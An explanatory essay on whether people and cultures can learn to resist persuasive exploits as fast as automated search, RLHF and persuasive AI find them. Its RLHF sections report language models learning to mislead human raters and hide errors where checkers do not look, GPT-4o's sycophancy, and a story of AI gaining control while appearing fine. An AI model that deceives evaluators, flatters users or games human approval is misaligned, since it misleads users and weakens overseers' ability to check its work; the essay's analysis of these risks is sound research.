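# Whether human and cultural adaptation can keep pace with automated exploit search

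## What exploits are and how people come to resist them

Advertisers, politicians, swindlers and friends all try to influence what people think and do. People who have met the same method often enough usually learn to discount it, but this takes time. Software can now produce large numbers of messages, measure how people respond to each, and keep the ones that work, all much faster than a salesman could. It is unclear whether people and their cultures can learn to resist new methods as fast as software finds them. The answer matters for advertising and news, and also for AI development, because companies train AI systems partly on what people say they like.

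An exploit, a term borrowed from computer security, is an input that gets a person to judge or act in a way they would reject if they understood what it was doing. A tactic is a reusable kind of exploit or persuasive move. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, give this example of a headline from Facebook: "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS… I Was SHOCKED!" The headline is the exploit. The tactic is withholding the fact readers need to decide whether the story is worth opening, so that they have to click to get it. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that posts like this drew many clicks, which pushed them higher in people's feeds. Yet when Facebook surveyed its users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking. People were clicking on posts they did not want more of, which is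 the sign of an exploit.

In AI training, the typical exploit is a wrong answer that looks right. Developers ask people, called raters, to compare or score a model's answers, and then use those judgements in training. Suppose a rater sees two answers to a medical question. One is correct but hesitant and in plain text, while the other is wrong but confident and neatly laid out under bold headings. A rater in a hurry may well pick the wrong one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides good evidence that confidence influences raters. In its tests, which varied how assertive the answers were, raters preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness skewed their judgement of errors.

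The evidence on formatting is harder to interpret. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning after controlling for the competing models and other formatting, and 11% higher odds after also controlling for length and language. But bold text may simply be more common in good answers, and it is not possible to tell from the votes whether this explains the result.

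Honest persuasion is supposed to differ from exploits because it works through a person's understanding. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as taking advantage of mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make a person's decisions worse. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client's body in the same conversation.

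Philosophers have also struggled to say what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason, and gives clear counterexamples to each. The book chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the possibility that no definition will work.

Asking whether a person would reject an influence if they understood it avoids some of these difficulties but raises others. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if the surgeon says that 10% die. By this test, the first wording is an exploit only if a patient who was shown both wordings would change their mind. Nobody can observe that directly, and a survey like Facebook's is only a rough substitute. The test also excludes some things that most people would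 call manipulation. A parent who buys a teenager a phone after weeks of nagging usually knows what the nagging was for. Understanding doesn't help the parent resist, but by definition it would help against an exploit, so it makes sense to ask how fast understanding spreads.

### Four routes to resistance

Adaptation means that a tactic works less well because people have learned about it, from experience or from a warning. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, call what people learn "persuasion knowledge", meaning their beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. People acquire this knowledge by at least four routes, at very different speeds.

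People learn from their own experience over months or years, and they learn best when a mistake costs them money. Credit-card penalties are not messages, but they show this kind of learning unusually clearly. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) followed about 128,000 American accounts over three years. Monthly fees fell by about 75% over the first four years of an account's life. Someone who had just paid a late fee was 40% less likely than average to pay one the next month, but this effect faded by 10 to 20% a month and had almost vanished after a year. Higher-income borrowers learned more than twice as fast as lower-income ones. The economists call their findings suggestive correlations because the data contain nothing on what the cardholders knew or noticed.

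A later British study suggests that people learn even less than the earlier data implied. In *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) also found that late fees dropped in the first months of a card's life, across some 243,000 new cards. But the entire drop came from people who switched on automatic payment after paying late. Those who kept relying on memory continued to incur fees at about 20% a month. The two results may be compatible, since automatic payment was still uncommon in the United States when the earlier data were collected, and the people who once remembered may be the ones who now automate. Either way, card holders had good conditions for learning, because a late fee is ground-truth feedback that they made a mistake, whereas a reader who believes a false but well-written answer may never find out that it was wrong.

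Word of mouth can be much quicker, because people can learn about a scam in conversation without first falling for it. In interviews for *International Students and Scams* (2025), personal contacts appeared to be a common source of news about scams, especially recent ones. But people may not pass warnings on. One student told nobody about a frightening scam for fear of spreading panic, while others never thought of reporting theirs or did not know whom to tell. Some people also do not believe the warnings they hear. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, found that family warnings often failed while an older relative still trusted the scammer. Some relatives trusted a new scheme even after the family had recovered their money from the old one.

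Knowing about scams seems to help people resist them. DeLiema, in *Insights*, summarises a survey of 1,375 American and Canadian consumers who had reported a scam, which found that a lack of prior knowledge was a risk factor for most types of scam. The consumer tip sheet *Exposed to Scams* (2019) reports that half of the people who did not engage with a scam already knew something about scams, and that 51% of people who said a cashier, bank teller or other third party had stepped in avoided losing money.

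Institutions can warn people or change the rules, but this generally takes months or years. Facebook first acted against headlines that withhold needed information in 2014, when it began lowering the rank of links that people opened and quickly abandoned. Publishers were still using such headlines in 2016. Staff then sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld needed information or exaggerated, and built software to detect the phrases typical of those that did, much as email spam filters do.

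Rules may do far more than warnings. In a separate study, Agarwal and other co-authors estimated that the CARD Act, a 2009 US law, saved consumers $12.6 billion a year by limiting credit-card fees. The law also required card issuers to show how much interest a customer would save by clearing a balance in 36 months, which raised the share of people paying at that rate by half a percentage point, from 5.7%. The fee limits protected people without requiring them to learn anything, but this also left them no better prepared for the next charge.

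The slowest change happens between generations, when children grow up taking for granted what their parents had to find out. Graham (2010), in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, compares such customs to antibodies and uses cigarettes as the example. Smoking went from a normal habit to a seedy one, which Graham says took "on the order of 100 years". Legislation helped, but Graham says it could not have passed if customs had not already shifted. Graham worries that technology now produces new temptations faster than customs can form around them. Cigarettes are a single case and probably an extreme one, since nicotine, unlike a headline, keeps people hooked even when they know what it does.

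### How automated search works

Automated exploit search is any process that generates many inputs, measures how people or a model of people respond, and keeps what works. The simplest version is the A/B test. A news site writes two headlines for the same story, shows each to a random group of readers, and keeps the one that gets more clicks. An editor or a program that runs thousands of these tests, and writes each new batch of headlines in the style of past winners, will gradually find what makes readers click, including whatever makes them click against their better judgement.

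Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a similar loop to train an AI model. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The main model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and after each batch the training software adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run, one continuous period of this optimization, lasts from hours to months. Developers use a reward model because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Once it is trained, the search can try vast numbers of answers without further human ratings.

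Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how this loop can find exploits that nobody asked for. They distinguish what developers want (a correct answer), what they can collect (the approval of people short of time) and what the software optimizes (a stand-in for that approval). They trained small language models with ordinary methods and had people check the results. On questions about a long text, with three minutes for each, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it. On programming tasks, with ten minutes for each, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The training hardly improved the models' performance on either task.

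They had picked up recognisable tactics. Some answers relied on selective or invented evidence, and others had a subtle fallacy hidden in a consistent argument. The faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. This last change is the most worrying for human adaptation, because training had steered the errors away from the places where people had already learned to look. The experiment measured how well the tactics worked, but not how long they would keep working.

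A search for exploits against a model of people finds some that work only on the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models with those of people and found large gaps for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favored more than people did. The gap was smaller, about 15%, for neatly structured answers, and preferences were similar for answers that agreed with the user. So flattery that scores well with a reward model will probably appeal to people too, while jargon may not.

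Exploits can also transfer from software to people. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes subtle changes to photographs, computed to make image-recognition software detect a cat where there was none. When people had to say which of two pictures looked more like a cat, even small changes shifted their choices by 2 to 3%. The effect was slight and the task artificial, but the pictures were designed without any human feedback.

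These loops don't require anyone to intend manipulation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which nobody did. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Users seemed to like it in A/B tests. Some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

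This case is mixed evidence of people's ability to adapt. People recognized the flattery within days, but it was crude, and one company could withdraw it from everyone at once. Philosophers still disagree about whether an algorithm without intentions can manipulate people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The definition of an exploit doesn't depend on the answer, because it is based on what the input does to the person.

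### The race in three quantities

Whether people keep pace depends on how long a search takes to find a tactic that works on them (*F*), how long they take to learn to resist it (*L*), and the share of resistance learned against one tactic that also protects against the next (the carry-over, *c*). If a search finds a new tactic every *F*, and each works until people learn to resist it, then about *L*/*F* tactics work at any one time. If people take a year to learn to resist each tactic and a search finds a new one every week, about 52 work at once. If the search finds one only every two years, people face no working tactic half the time.

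Carry-over can greatly change the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that every lesson reduces the force of all later tactics by a share *c* and that nobody forgets. After *n* lessons, a new tactic has (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup> of the force it would have had without them. After twenty lessons, that is about 12% if *c* is 10% and about 82% if *c* is 1%. People do forget, as the card holders did, and a search that keeps whatever works will favour tactics that old lessons do not cover, so *c* depends on both the public and the searcher. *L* also varies. It may depend on how common a tactic has become, and it could be very long for raters who seldom learn whether they judged correctly.

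People who think that optimizers outpace human adaptation expect *F* to shrink to the length of a training run or less, while *L* stays at months or years and little carries over. Those who think that people and cultures keep up expect much to carry over, because new tactics mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, and they point out that earlier alarms, such as the one over subliminal advertising, were greatly exaggerated. Others would rely for defence on machine filters, software that blocks, ranks or labels messages before a person reads them, because they think only these can learn as fast as the search does.

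## The case that optimizers outrun human adaptation

Graham, a programmer and start-up investor, fears that customs will fall behind if they form as slowly as those against smoking did, because technology keeps concentrating things people already like. Opium became heroin, and checkers and solitaire gave way to games such as World of Warcraft. The same process cures diseases, and Graham doubts that any society short of a police state could block only the harmful results.

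People without customs to protect them have to work out for themselves what to avoid. Graham suggests it may become reasonable to suspect everything new, but thinks even this would not be enough, because familiar things change too. The internet, for example, became addictive while Graham was already using it. A website that constantly runs A/B tests changes in the same way, so a visitor who rightly judged it harmless last year may be wrong about it now. Adopting a ready-made set of customs would be quicker, and Graham suspects some Americans turned to evangelical Christianity partly as a defence against drugs. But such sets include a lot else, including, in Graham's view, a rejection of science.

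Cigarettes are limited evidence for this argument because they show how long one custom took to form, while Graham's conclusion depends on how many customs a society can form at once. A society could take a century to form each custom and still not fall further behind if it formed enough of them in parallel. Graham also doesn't measure how fast new temptations arrive, relying instead on examples and the remark that nobody doubts the acceleration.

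### Persuaders that learn from everyone

Kokotajlo (2020), an AI risk researcher, made a similar argument about messages in *Persuasion Tools*. The tools are software that analyses audiences, chooses what appears in their feeds, talks to them, or coaches someone else to do so. Kokotajlo accepts that people have grown wise to persuaders in the past, but argues that those persuaders learned slowly, from late and unreliable signs of what had worked, while the new tools can learn constantly and from the whole population.

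This gives the software far more evidence than the people it targets, as well as greater speed. Someone who falls for a message learns from that experience and perhaps from a few friends. The software uses data from everyone who saw the message, including those who ignored it, and can compare their responses with responses to thousands of other versions.

Kokotajlo also thinks that many persuasive strategies have gone unused because no human ever had enough data to perfect them. In one invented example, a program has learned that a certain kind of listener becomes flustered when someone raises a philosophical puzzle and then challenges them to justify a prejudice against machine consciousness. If the program then expresses sympathy and changes the subject, half of these listeners will accept an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% normally. People might learn very little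 from experience with such a strategy, because no single step looks suspicious and a listener who changed their mind a week later would have no reason to connect it with the earlier conversation.

Some people may not want to resist. In the discussion under the post, Kokotajlo predicted that many would use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their belief in an ideology they already held. If they understand what the tool does, this isn't an exploit in the sense used here, but it would still leave them less likely to look for faults in messages from their own side.

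Kokotajlo nonetheless expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, and defences to improve along with them, so that people's collective judgement would get worse but not collapse. Kokotajlo did not rule out a more extreme outcome, and thought even a small decline would matter because a society that reasons worse is slower to notice its other problems. Chatbots have since become far more persuasive. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a study in which an AI persuaded people on British policy questions better than elite debaters did. The study is good evidence that AI can be persuasive, but a persuasive argument need not be an exploit, and people who met the same AI every day might learn to discount what it says.

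### Why unfamiliar inputs might defeat human judgement

A fast search stays ahead only if many tactics remain to be found. The cryptographer Wei Dai gives one reason to think they do, based on a comparison between human judgement and machine learning systems. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists AI manipulation of people, whether intended or not, among the dangers of putting people in unfamiliar situations. Dai explained the reasoning in earlier essays.

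Machine learning systems tend to make mistakes when their inputs differ from their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They also tend to make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, such as the altered photographs described above. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems, since evolution and upbringing also prepared people for a limited range of situations.

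To show how quickly moral instincts become unreliable, Dai imagines a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. Would it be wrong to shut the game down? Would it matter if the player saved it first but never meant to resume it, or if an identical copy was running on the same computer? Few people would trust their instincts about such cases. Always leaving the game running is not safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

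Adversarial inputs are worse than merely unfamiliar ones because a search selects them for causing human errors. Dai points out that manipulation is easy to optimize, since the searcher only has to check whether the target has accepted the desired values or started acting as desired. The searcher doesn't need to be hostile. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what somebody most wanted might test many possibilities and settle on one that merely appealed to a weakness. If asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

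Dai originally saw human errors as similar to rare bugs in a mostly reliable program. The comparison with machine learning led Dai to a much more pessimistic view, that people behave sensibly only within a small and poorly defined range of inputs and badly almost everywhere around it. People can adapt to rare weaknesses by learning about them one at a time, and a search will gradually run out of new ones. But if weaknesses are everywhere, there will be more to find however much people learn.

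An AI safety researcher who replied to Dai thought the analogy weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and can often tell when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas machine learning systems fail on inputs almost identical to ones they handle correctly. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, which often protects people from other people. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Dai doubted that the check would work against a much more powerful search, and suggested that Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories show human persuaders already defeating it.

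These examples show that human judgement can fail badly, but not that it fails almost everywhere outside familiar conditions. The altered photographs had only a slight effect on people, which is some evidence for the critic. But the researchers designed those photographs to fool software, and a search that tested its pictures on people might have found much stronger effects.

### Ideas that no longer need people

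Some harmful ideas also die out without anyone learning to resist them, because their believers suffer so badly. Kulveit gives an example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856, a young woman in southern Africa prophesied that the Xhosa people's ancestors would return and drive out the British if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today.

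Kulveit argues that ideas that spread mainly between AI systems would escape this limit, because they could survive without their human believers. In a harmless early case, Google's AI drew on an old Reddit joke and recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending glue.

Readers of the essay raised good objections. The Xhosa now number more than nine million, so the prophecy hardly destroyed its hosts, and an idea that does not depend on people might be neutral for them rather than harmful. The belief may also have died simply because everyone could see that the ancestors had not returned. But if Kulveit is right that this kind of selection will weaken, people will have to rely more on noticing harmful ideas for themselves.

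### The argument in four premises

These writers' concerns fit together into an argument that none of them states in full:

1. People learn to resist a tactic only after someone has met it.
2. Experience, conversation and warnings take weeks to decades to spread that resistance.
3. Automated search finds new tactics that work within hours to months.
4. Resistance to one tactic gives little protection against the next.

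If all four premises are true, people will regularly face tactics they have not learned to resist, and will face more of them as searches get faster. The total harm would also depend on how strong the tactics were, since fifty weak tactics might do less damage than one strong one. One can therefore consistently believe, as Kokotajlo did, that persuaders are gaining a speed advantage and that the effects will be gradual.

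The first premise is partly true by definition, because nobody can learn about a tactic that is unknown to everyone. But the public need not be the first to encounter it. A company or government could run the search itself, try the resulting tactics on volunteers, and warn people before anyone else used them. General wariness can also protect people from tactics that nobody has seen, although someone who suspected everything new would reject a lot of good advice. If early warnings or wariness worked well enough, the speed of the search would matter much less.

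The second premise is an empirical claim about delay, and it is sometimes false. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, for example. If a search found one new tactic a week and people learned to resist each one in three days, they would face a working tactic less than half the time. But people may take far longer to notice a tactic that leaves no visible sign.

How many lessons people can absorb each year may matter even more than how long each one takes. In the earlier example, a new tactic appears every week and people need a year to learn about each one. The number of tactics that still work stays at about 52 only if people can learn about all of them in parallel. If they can absorb only ten lessons a year, that number will eventually grow by 42 every year. Graham, Kokotajlo and Dai don't estimate this limit, but a version of the argument in which people keep falling further behind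 depends on it.

There is good evidence that the loop behind the third premise can run in hours. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has described a system that uses people's interactions with a model to produce a new version every five hours. For another model, which suggests code to programmers, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Learning from real users also avoids the errors that come from simulating them, so this kind of search is less likely to pursue exploits that work only on simulated users.

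Although a cycle takes only a few hours, a search might need hundreds of cycles to find a new tactic, or might find only variations on tactics that people already know. It might also find a real improvement rather than a tactic. Cursor's new suggestion model, for example, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, most likely because its suggestions were more useful. If really new tactics take years to find, people could keep learning about each one as they did before.

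The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If resistance does carry over, a fast search partly defeats itself, because each tactic that people see through helps them resist later ones. If people learn one lesson a week, forget none, and each lesson weakens new tactics by 1%, a new tactic will have about 59% of its original force after a year. If each lesson weakens them by 10%, it will have less than 1%. A slower search that taught people only one lesson in that year would leave new tactics with 99% or 90% of their force. So a fast optimizer wins only if people forget quickly, cannot absorb so many lessons, or have so many unrelated weaknesses that each lesson helps little against the next tactic.

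In *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area*, the machine learning researcher Steinhardt (2026) seems to expect something like this. Steinhardt thinks more and more people will become vulnerable as AI improves, and in the worst case everyone will. Many of the people harmed so far were children, elderly or already mentally ill, but others have been harmed too. Scammers used faked live video to impersonate the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup on a call, and persuaded an employee to send them $25.6 million in 15 transactions.

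Impersonation is an old tactic, and seeing and hearing a colleague used to be a good way to check for it. Knowing how to spot forged emails would have given someone little protection against a forged video call, but a habit of calling the finance chief back on a known number before sending money would probably have protected them from both.

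## The case that people and cultures keep up

People who expect humans to keep up think much of human judgement works like the habit of calling back before sending money, which protects people even from tricks they have never seen. In their view, people already doubt strangers who want something before they learn about any particular tactic, and a new tactic has to overcome that doubt to do harm.

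### Why easy exploits should be rare

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made an evolutionary argument that people are hard to manipulate. If a simple trick reliably controlled human behaviour, earlier humans would have used it. Anyone whom a stranger could easily talk out of food or into a fight would probably have left fewer descendants, so people today descend mostly from those who resisted.

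The argument applies only to short conversations with someone the listener has no reason to trust, and only to changes in behaviour that matter. It doesn't imply that people can resist a friend or a spouse, or that they will take care over trivial choices such as which headline to click.

Barnes thought the evidence on persuasion was mixed but found no clear example of an easy method that worked on large numbers of people. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. Political canvassing had little effect. The propaganda studies Barnes looked at found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, though often from only a few minutes of television a week. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, achieved little, but Barnes suspected that it was badly run. All these persuaders were human, and most had very little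 time for each person.

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist who wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), said in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that animals keep communicating only if both sender and receiver benefit on average. If listening did more harm than good, receivers would evolve to stop, much as cave animals lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, and the dogs can rely on this signal because a sick or old gazelle can't do it. A foetus has no comparable way to show its mother how much food it really needs, so each produces large amounts of hormones to counteract the other's, without conveying any information.

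Mercier therefore argues that humans probably started out wary and were able to become more open to what others told them because they got better at checking it. He rejects the popular picture of an arms race in which gullible people slowly became suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, whereas humans depend on one another for most of what they know.

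But listening can benefit people on average even if one message in a hundred is a successful trick, and selection would do little about tricks that were rare or did little harm. Mercier, for example, once gave twenty euros to a stranger who posed as a doctor with a lost wallet. The argument suggests that a clever talker in the distant past was unlikely to find reliable exploits with little effort, but it gives much less reason to rule out exploits that take a million trials to find.

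### How vigilance works

Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. They compared these mechanisms to how people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, usually without noticing, and take more care when somebody behaves oddly.

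Some of this vigilance concerns the speaker, who has to be both competent and well-meaning to be worth believing. Children as young as three prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

A well-known series of experiments seemed to show the opposite, that people automatically believe what they hear and reject falsehoods only afterwards. Participants read statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When something distracted them from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other psychologists used statements whose falsehood would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief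 disappeared.

People are also vigilant about the content of a message. In Mercier's account, they compare it with what they already believe. If the two clash, they reject the message unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. Even on a neutral question such as the length of the Nile, people who hear another person's estimate move only about a third of the way towards it.

When people are unsure, they tend to keep the beliefs they have. Mercier cites research suggesting that tired or distracted listeners stop changing their minds, although many people assume they are easier to persuade. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them study communist texts, but almost none sincerely converted.

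If Mercier is right, most new tactics are weak from the start, so people could face dozens of them at once without much harm.

On the same account, vigilance is weakest against messages that don't clash with people's existing beliefs. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) describes these mechanisms as leading people to reject messages that do clash. A message that agrees with those beliefs passes the first check easily, which may help explain why ChatGPT's flattery did well in A/B tests. People who ask a chatbot about something they know nothing about also have few beliefs that a wrong answer could contradict.

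Mercier's partial answer is that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. Someone who had seen evidence of murder by an intelligence agency would probably be too frightened to talk about it, while people who say that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks give public lectures. People take less care over beliefs that have no consequences for them, which Mercier thinks is sensible, although such beliefs can still harm society if enough people hold them. This answer doesn't help with the faulty programs that people approved in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because people who accept a program usually run it.

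### Rising difficulty and faster warnings

A blogger who replied to Graham in 2019 accepted that technology was accelerating but thought Graham had overlooked that the remaining ways to make things more addictive are harder to find. People worked out long ago how to turn opium into heroin, for example. Better technology may therefore not produce new methods any faster. Science seems to show the same pattern, since it now takes many more scientists to make the same number of discoveries.

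Whether people can keep up depends on how quickly new tactics become harder to find. Suppose a search can run twice as many trials every year, and each new tactic takes 10% more trials to find than the last. The two trends then offset each other, and the search finds about seven tactics every year (ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3). If each tactic takes only 5% more trials than the last, the search finds about 14 a year. People who can adapt to ten new tactics a year would keep up in the first case and fall further behind each year in the second. If the difficulty rises by a fixed number of trials each time, rather than by a percentage, the search finds more tactics each year.

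The blogger doesn't estimate this rate, and it probably isn't constant. The easy exploits people have already found were easy for people, but a new method can make different ones easy, as live video forgery did for the criminals who robbed Arup.

The novelist Doctorow (2018), in *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, gives an economic reason why searches may stall. In 2010, Graham had named the online game FarmVille as an example of a newly addictive pleasure. Eight years later, Doctorow described it as a past craze. Most players had grown resistant to it, developing what he calls callouses, and its maker, Zynga, no longer earned enough to pay for research that might have found new weaknesses. Slot machines also bore most people eventually, but the few who never tire of them spend enough to support the industry.

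Doctorow expects new tactics to keep appearing and some people to remain susceptible to the old ones, but he thinks each tactic will eventually stop working on most people. This is plausible for games that were expensive to develop. Automation weakens the argument because a search that costs very little can be profitable with only a few victims, as slot machines are. Graham's essay also named Facebook, which has lasted much longer than FarmVille, perhaps because it keeps changing.

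Warnings also spread faster than they used to. It took decades for people to change their minds about smoking, but a screenshot of a new scam can reach thousands of people within hours. This shortens the time between the first person noticing a tactic and others hearing about it, though it doesn't help the first person notice.

Fast warnings also work best when many people have met the same thing. Mercier argues that messages tailored to one person will spread poorly, because people like to discuss what others have also seen, and an argument that fits one person perfectly may not appeal to their friends. That limits the reach of personalised persuasion, but it limits warnings too, because nobody can warn friends about an argument that a chatbot made to only one of them, while they can easily discuss a headline they all saw.

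### Cues that an optimizer can supply

Vigilance evolved to deal with human persuaders, and it relies partly on cues that are easy to read. Sperber and colleagues accept that it takes effort to judge how far to trust each speaker on each topic, so people often make do with general impressions. In one experiment they describe, participants saw faces for a tenth of a second, and their judgements of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.73 with judgements made with no time limit. People are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the speaker is three years old.

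Some signs of competence used to be hard to fake. People who wrote fluently and used technical terms correctly had usually spent years learning the subject, so readers could reasonably trust them. Language models can write this way about almost anything, including things they get wrong. A search that rewards whatever people approve of will also strengthen these signs, since raters prefer assertive answers.

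Barnes took such dangers seriously despite the evolutionary argument. In 2021, Barnes gave rough odds that three kinds of persuasive AI would be possible with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

- 15% for an AI that could talk to someone who knew it might lie and show them fake videos, and still have an even chance of becoming the source they trusted most for the next few days.
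- 30% for a companion that would have an even chance of forming an emotional bond with its user within months, and would then influence them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner.
- 30% for an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that about half of people would trust it over their friends on questions they could not check, and let it filter their information.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". They are still high for something evolution should have made difficult, partly because of cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report whether it changed their minds. Barnes noted that such reports are an imperfect guide to lasting changes in belief.

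The evolutionary argument also doesn't apply to the companion or the assistant at all, because neither is a stranger making a quick pitch. The assistant is an especially hard case for theories of vigilance. If it has given good advice about recipes and train times for a year, its user has the same kind of evidence that three-year-olds use to choose whom to believe. Trusting its advice about a pension would be a normal use of vigilance, but could still be a mistake if the company behind it earned a commission on pensions.

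### How defenders answer

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people should not worry about AI making public debate much worse, though he admitted knowing little about language models. His main reason was that people have limited attention. The internet already holds far more articles than anyone will read, so another thousand would change little, and even the most persuasive book ever written would mostly reach people who already have strong views. He added that readers stop listening to outlets that keep exaggerating, and that reliable journalists can also use AI to make true stories more engaging.

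These points are much stronger for articles than for conversations, since someone talking to a chatbot is already paying attention. Mercier thinks people do change their minds when someone they have no reason to distrust discusses a subject with them and answers their objections. In one experiment, 20-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights had a small but measurable effect on attitudes. Mercier found it hard to imagine how anyone could hold such conversations on a large scale, but chatbots make this easy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study of elite debaters mentioned earlier, covered 18,978 conversations, according to Clark.

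Recent elections give the defenders better support. *Misinformation reloaded?*, which Mercier wrote with the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, argued in 2023 that people were exaggerating the danger from AI-generated misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025) then reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. The elections were a real test of the alarmists' predictions, which did badly. But the models were much weaker than today's, and the test covered political opinions, which people are unusually stubborn about.

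Defenders also rely on culture, which can protect people whose own judgement fails. People have been able to fake photographs for decades, but most readers still believe a picture in the *New York Times*, because the newspaper's reputation would suffer if the picture turned out to be fake. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* describes the press as a social system for supplying information good enough to act on, though it also considers how poorly such institutions fit the digital environment. AI companies have reputations to protect too, but only errors that somebody discovers will damage those reputations, and training can make errors harder to discover.

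Mercier agrees that if trusted sources disappeared, people would probably become more stubborn and keep the opinions they already had. He thinks people already reject good information, such as evidence that vaccines work, more often than they accept bad information. Greater stubbornness would make exploits less effective, but a patient who had learned to ignore persuasive machines would also ignore one that had correctly spotted a tumour.

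## The case for handing the defence to machines

Software that screens messages before people read them could spare people the choice between believing too much and ignoring good advice. Spam filters already do this crudely. If filters improved as fast as the software that searches for exploits, the time people take to learn about a tactic would matter much less, because few would ever encounter it.

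Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, defended this idea in a discussion with Wei Dai about Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, people train AI systems to produce results that look good, and gradually lose control of the world while everything still looks fine. Dai asked why the people in the story had not gone collectively insane first, since nations, political factions and individuals could all use AI to bombard one another with propaganda. Christiano replied that by the time AI could do that much damage, it would also be shielding most people from ever encountering such messages. The story assumes a society that handles AI more competently than Christiano expected, so his reply was a claim about what could work rather than a forecast.

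### Why an equally skilled defender could spot an attack

Suppose a pension fund with high fees wants Anna, who has just retired, to move her savings there. Its software drafts a thousand messages, predicts how likely each is to persuade her, and picks the most persuasive one for a salesman to send: "My sister moved her pension to this fund and is delighted. It closes to new members on Friday." The software had to predict the message's effect to pick it, and if Anna's own software predicts equally well, it can make the same prediction before she reads the message. It might find that she has a 40% chance of moving her pension if she reads the whole message, but only a 5% chance without the sentence about the deadline. A deadline is no reason to think that the fund is good, so the software can warn Anna not to let it rush her.

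Christiano concluded that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. This doesn't quite follow, because the two sides need different information. The fund's software needs only the 40%, but Anna's software also has to judge whether the 40% is a bad sign. A large, predictable effect can be healthy. For example, a message that her house is on fire would make her leave almost every time. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job because success at manipulation is easy to measure, while it is much less clear how to train software to tell manipulation from useful information.

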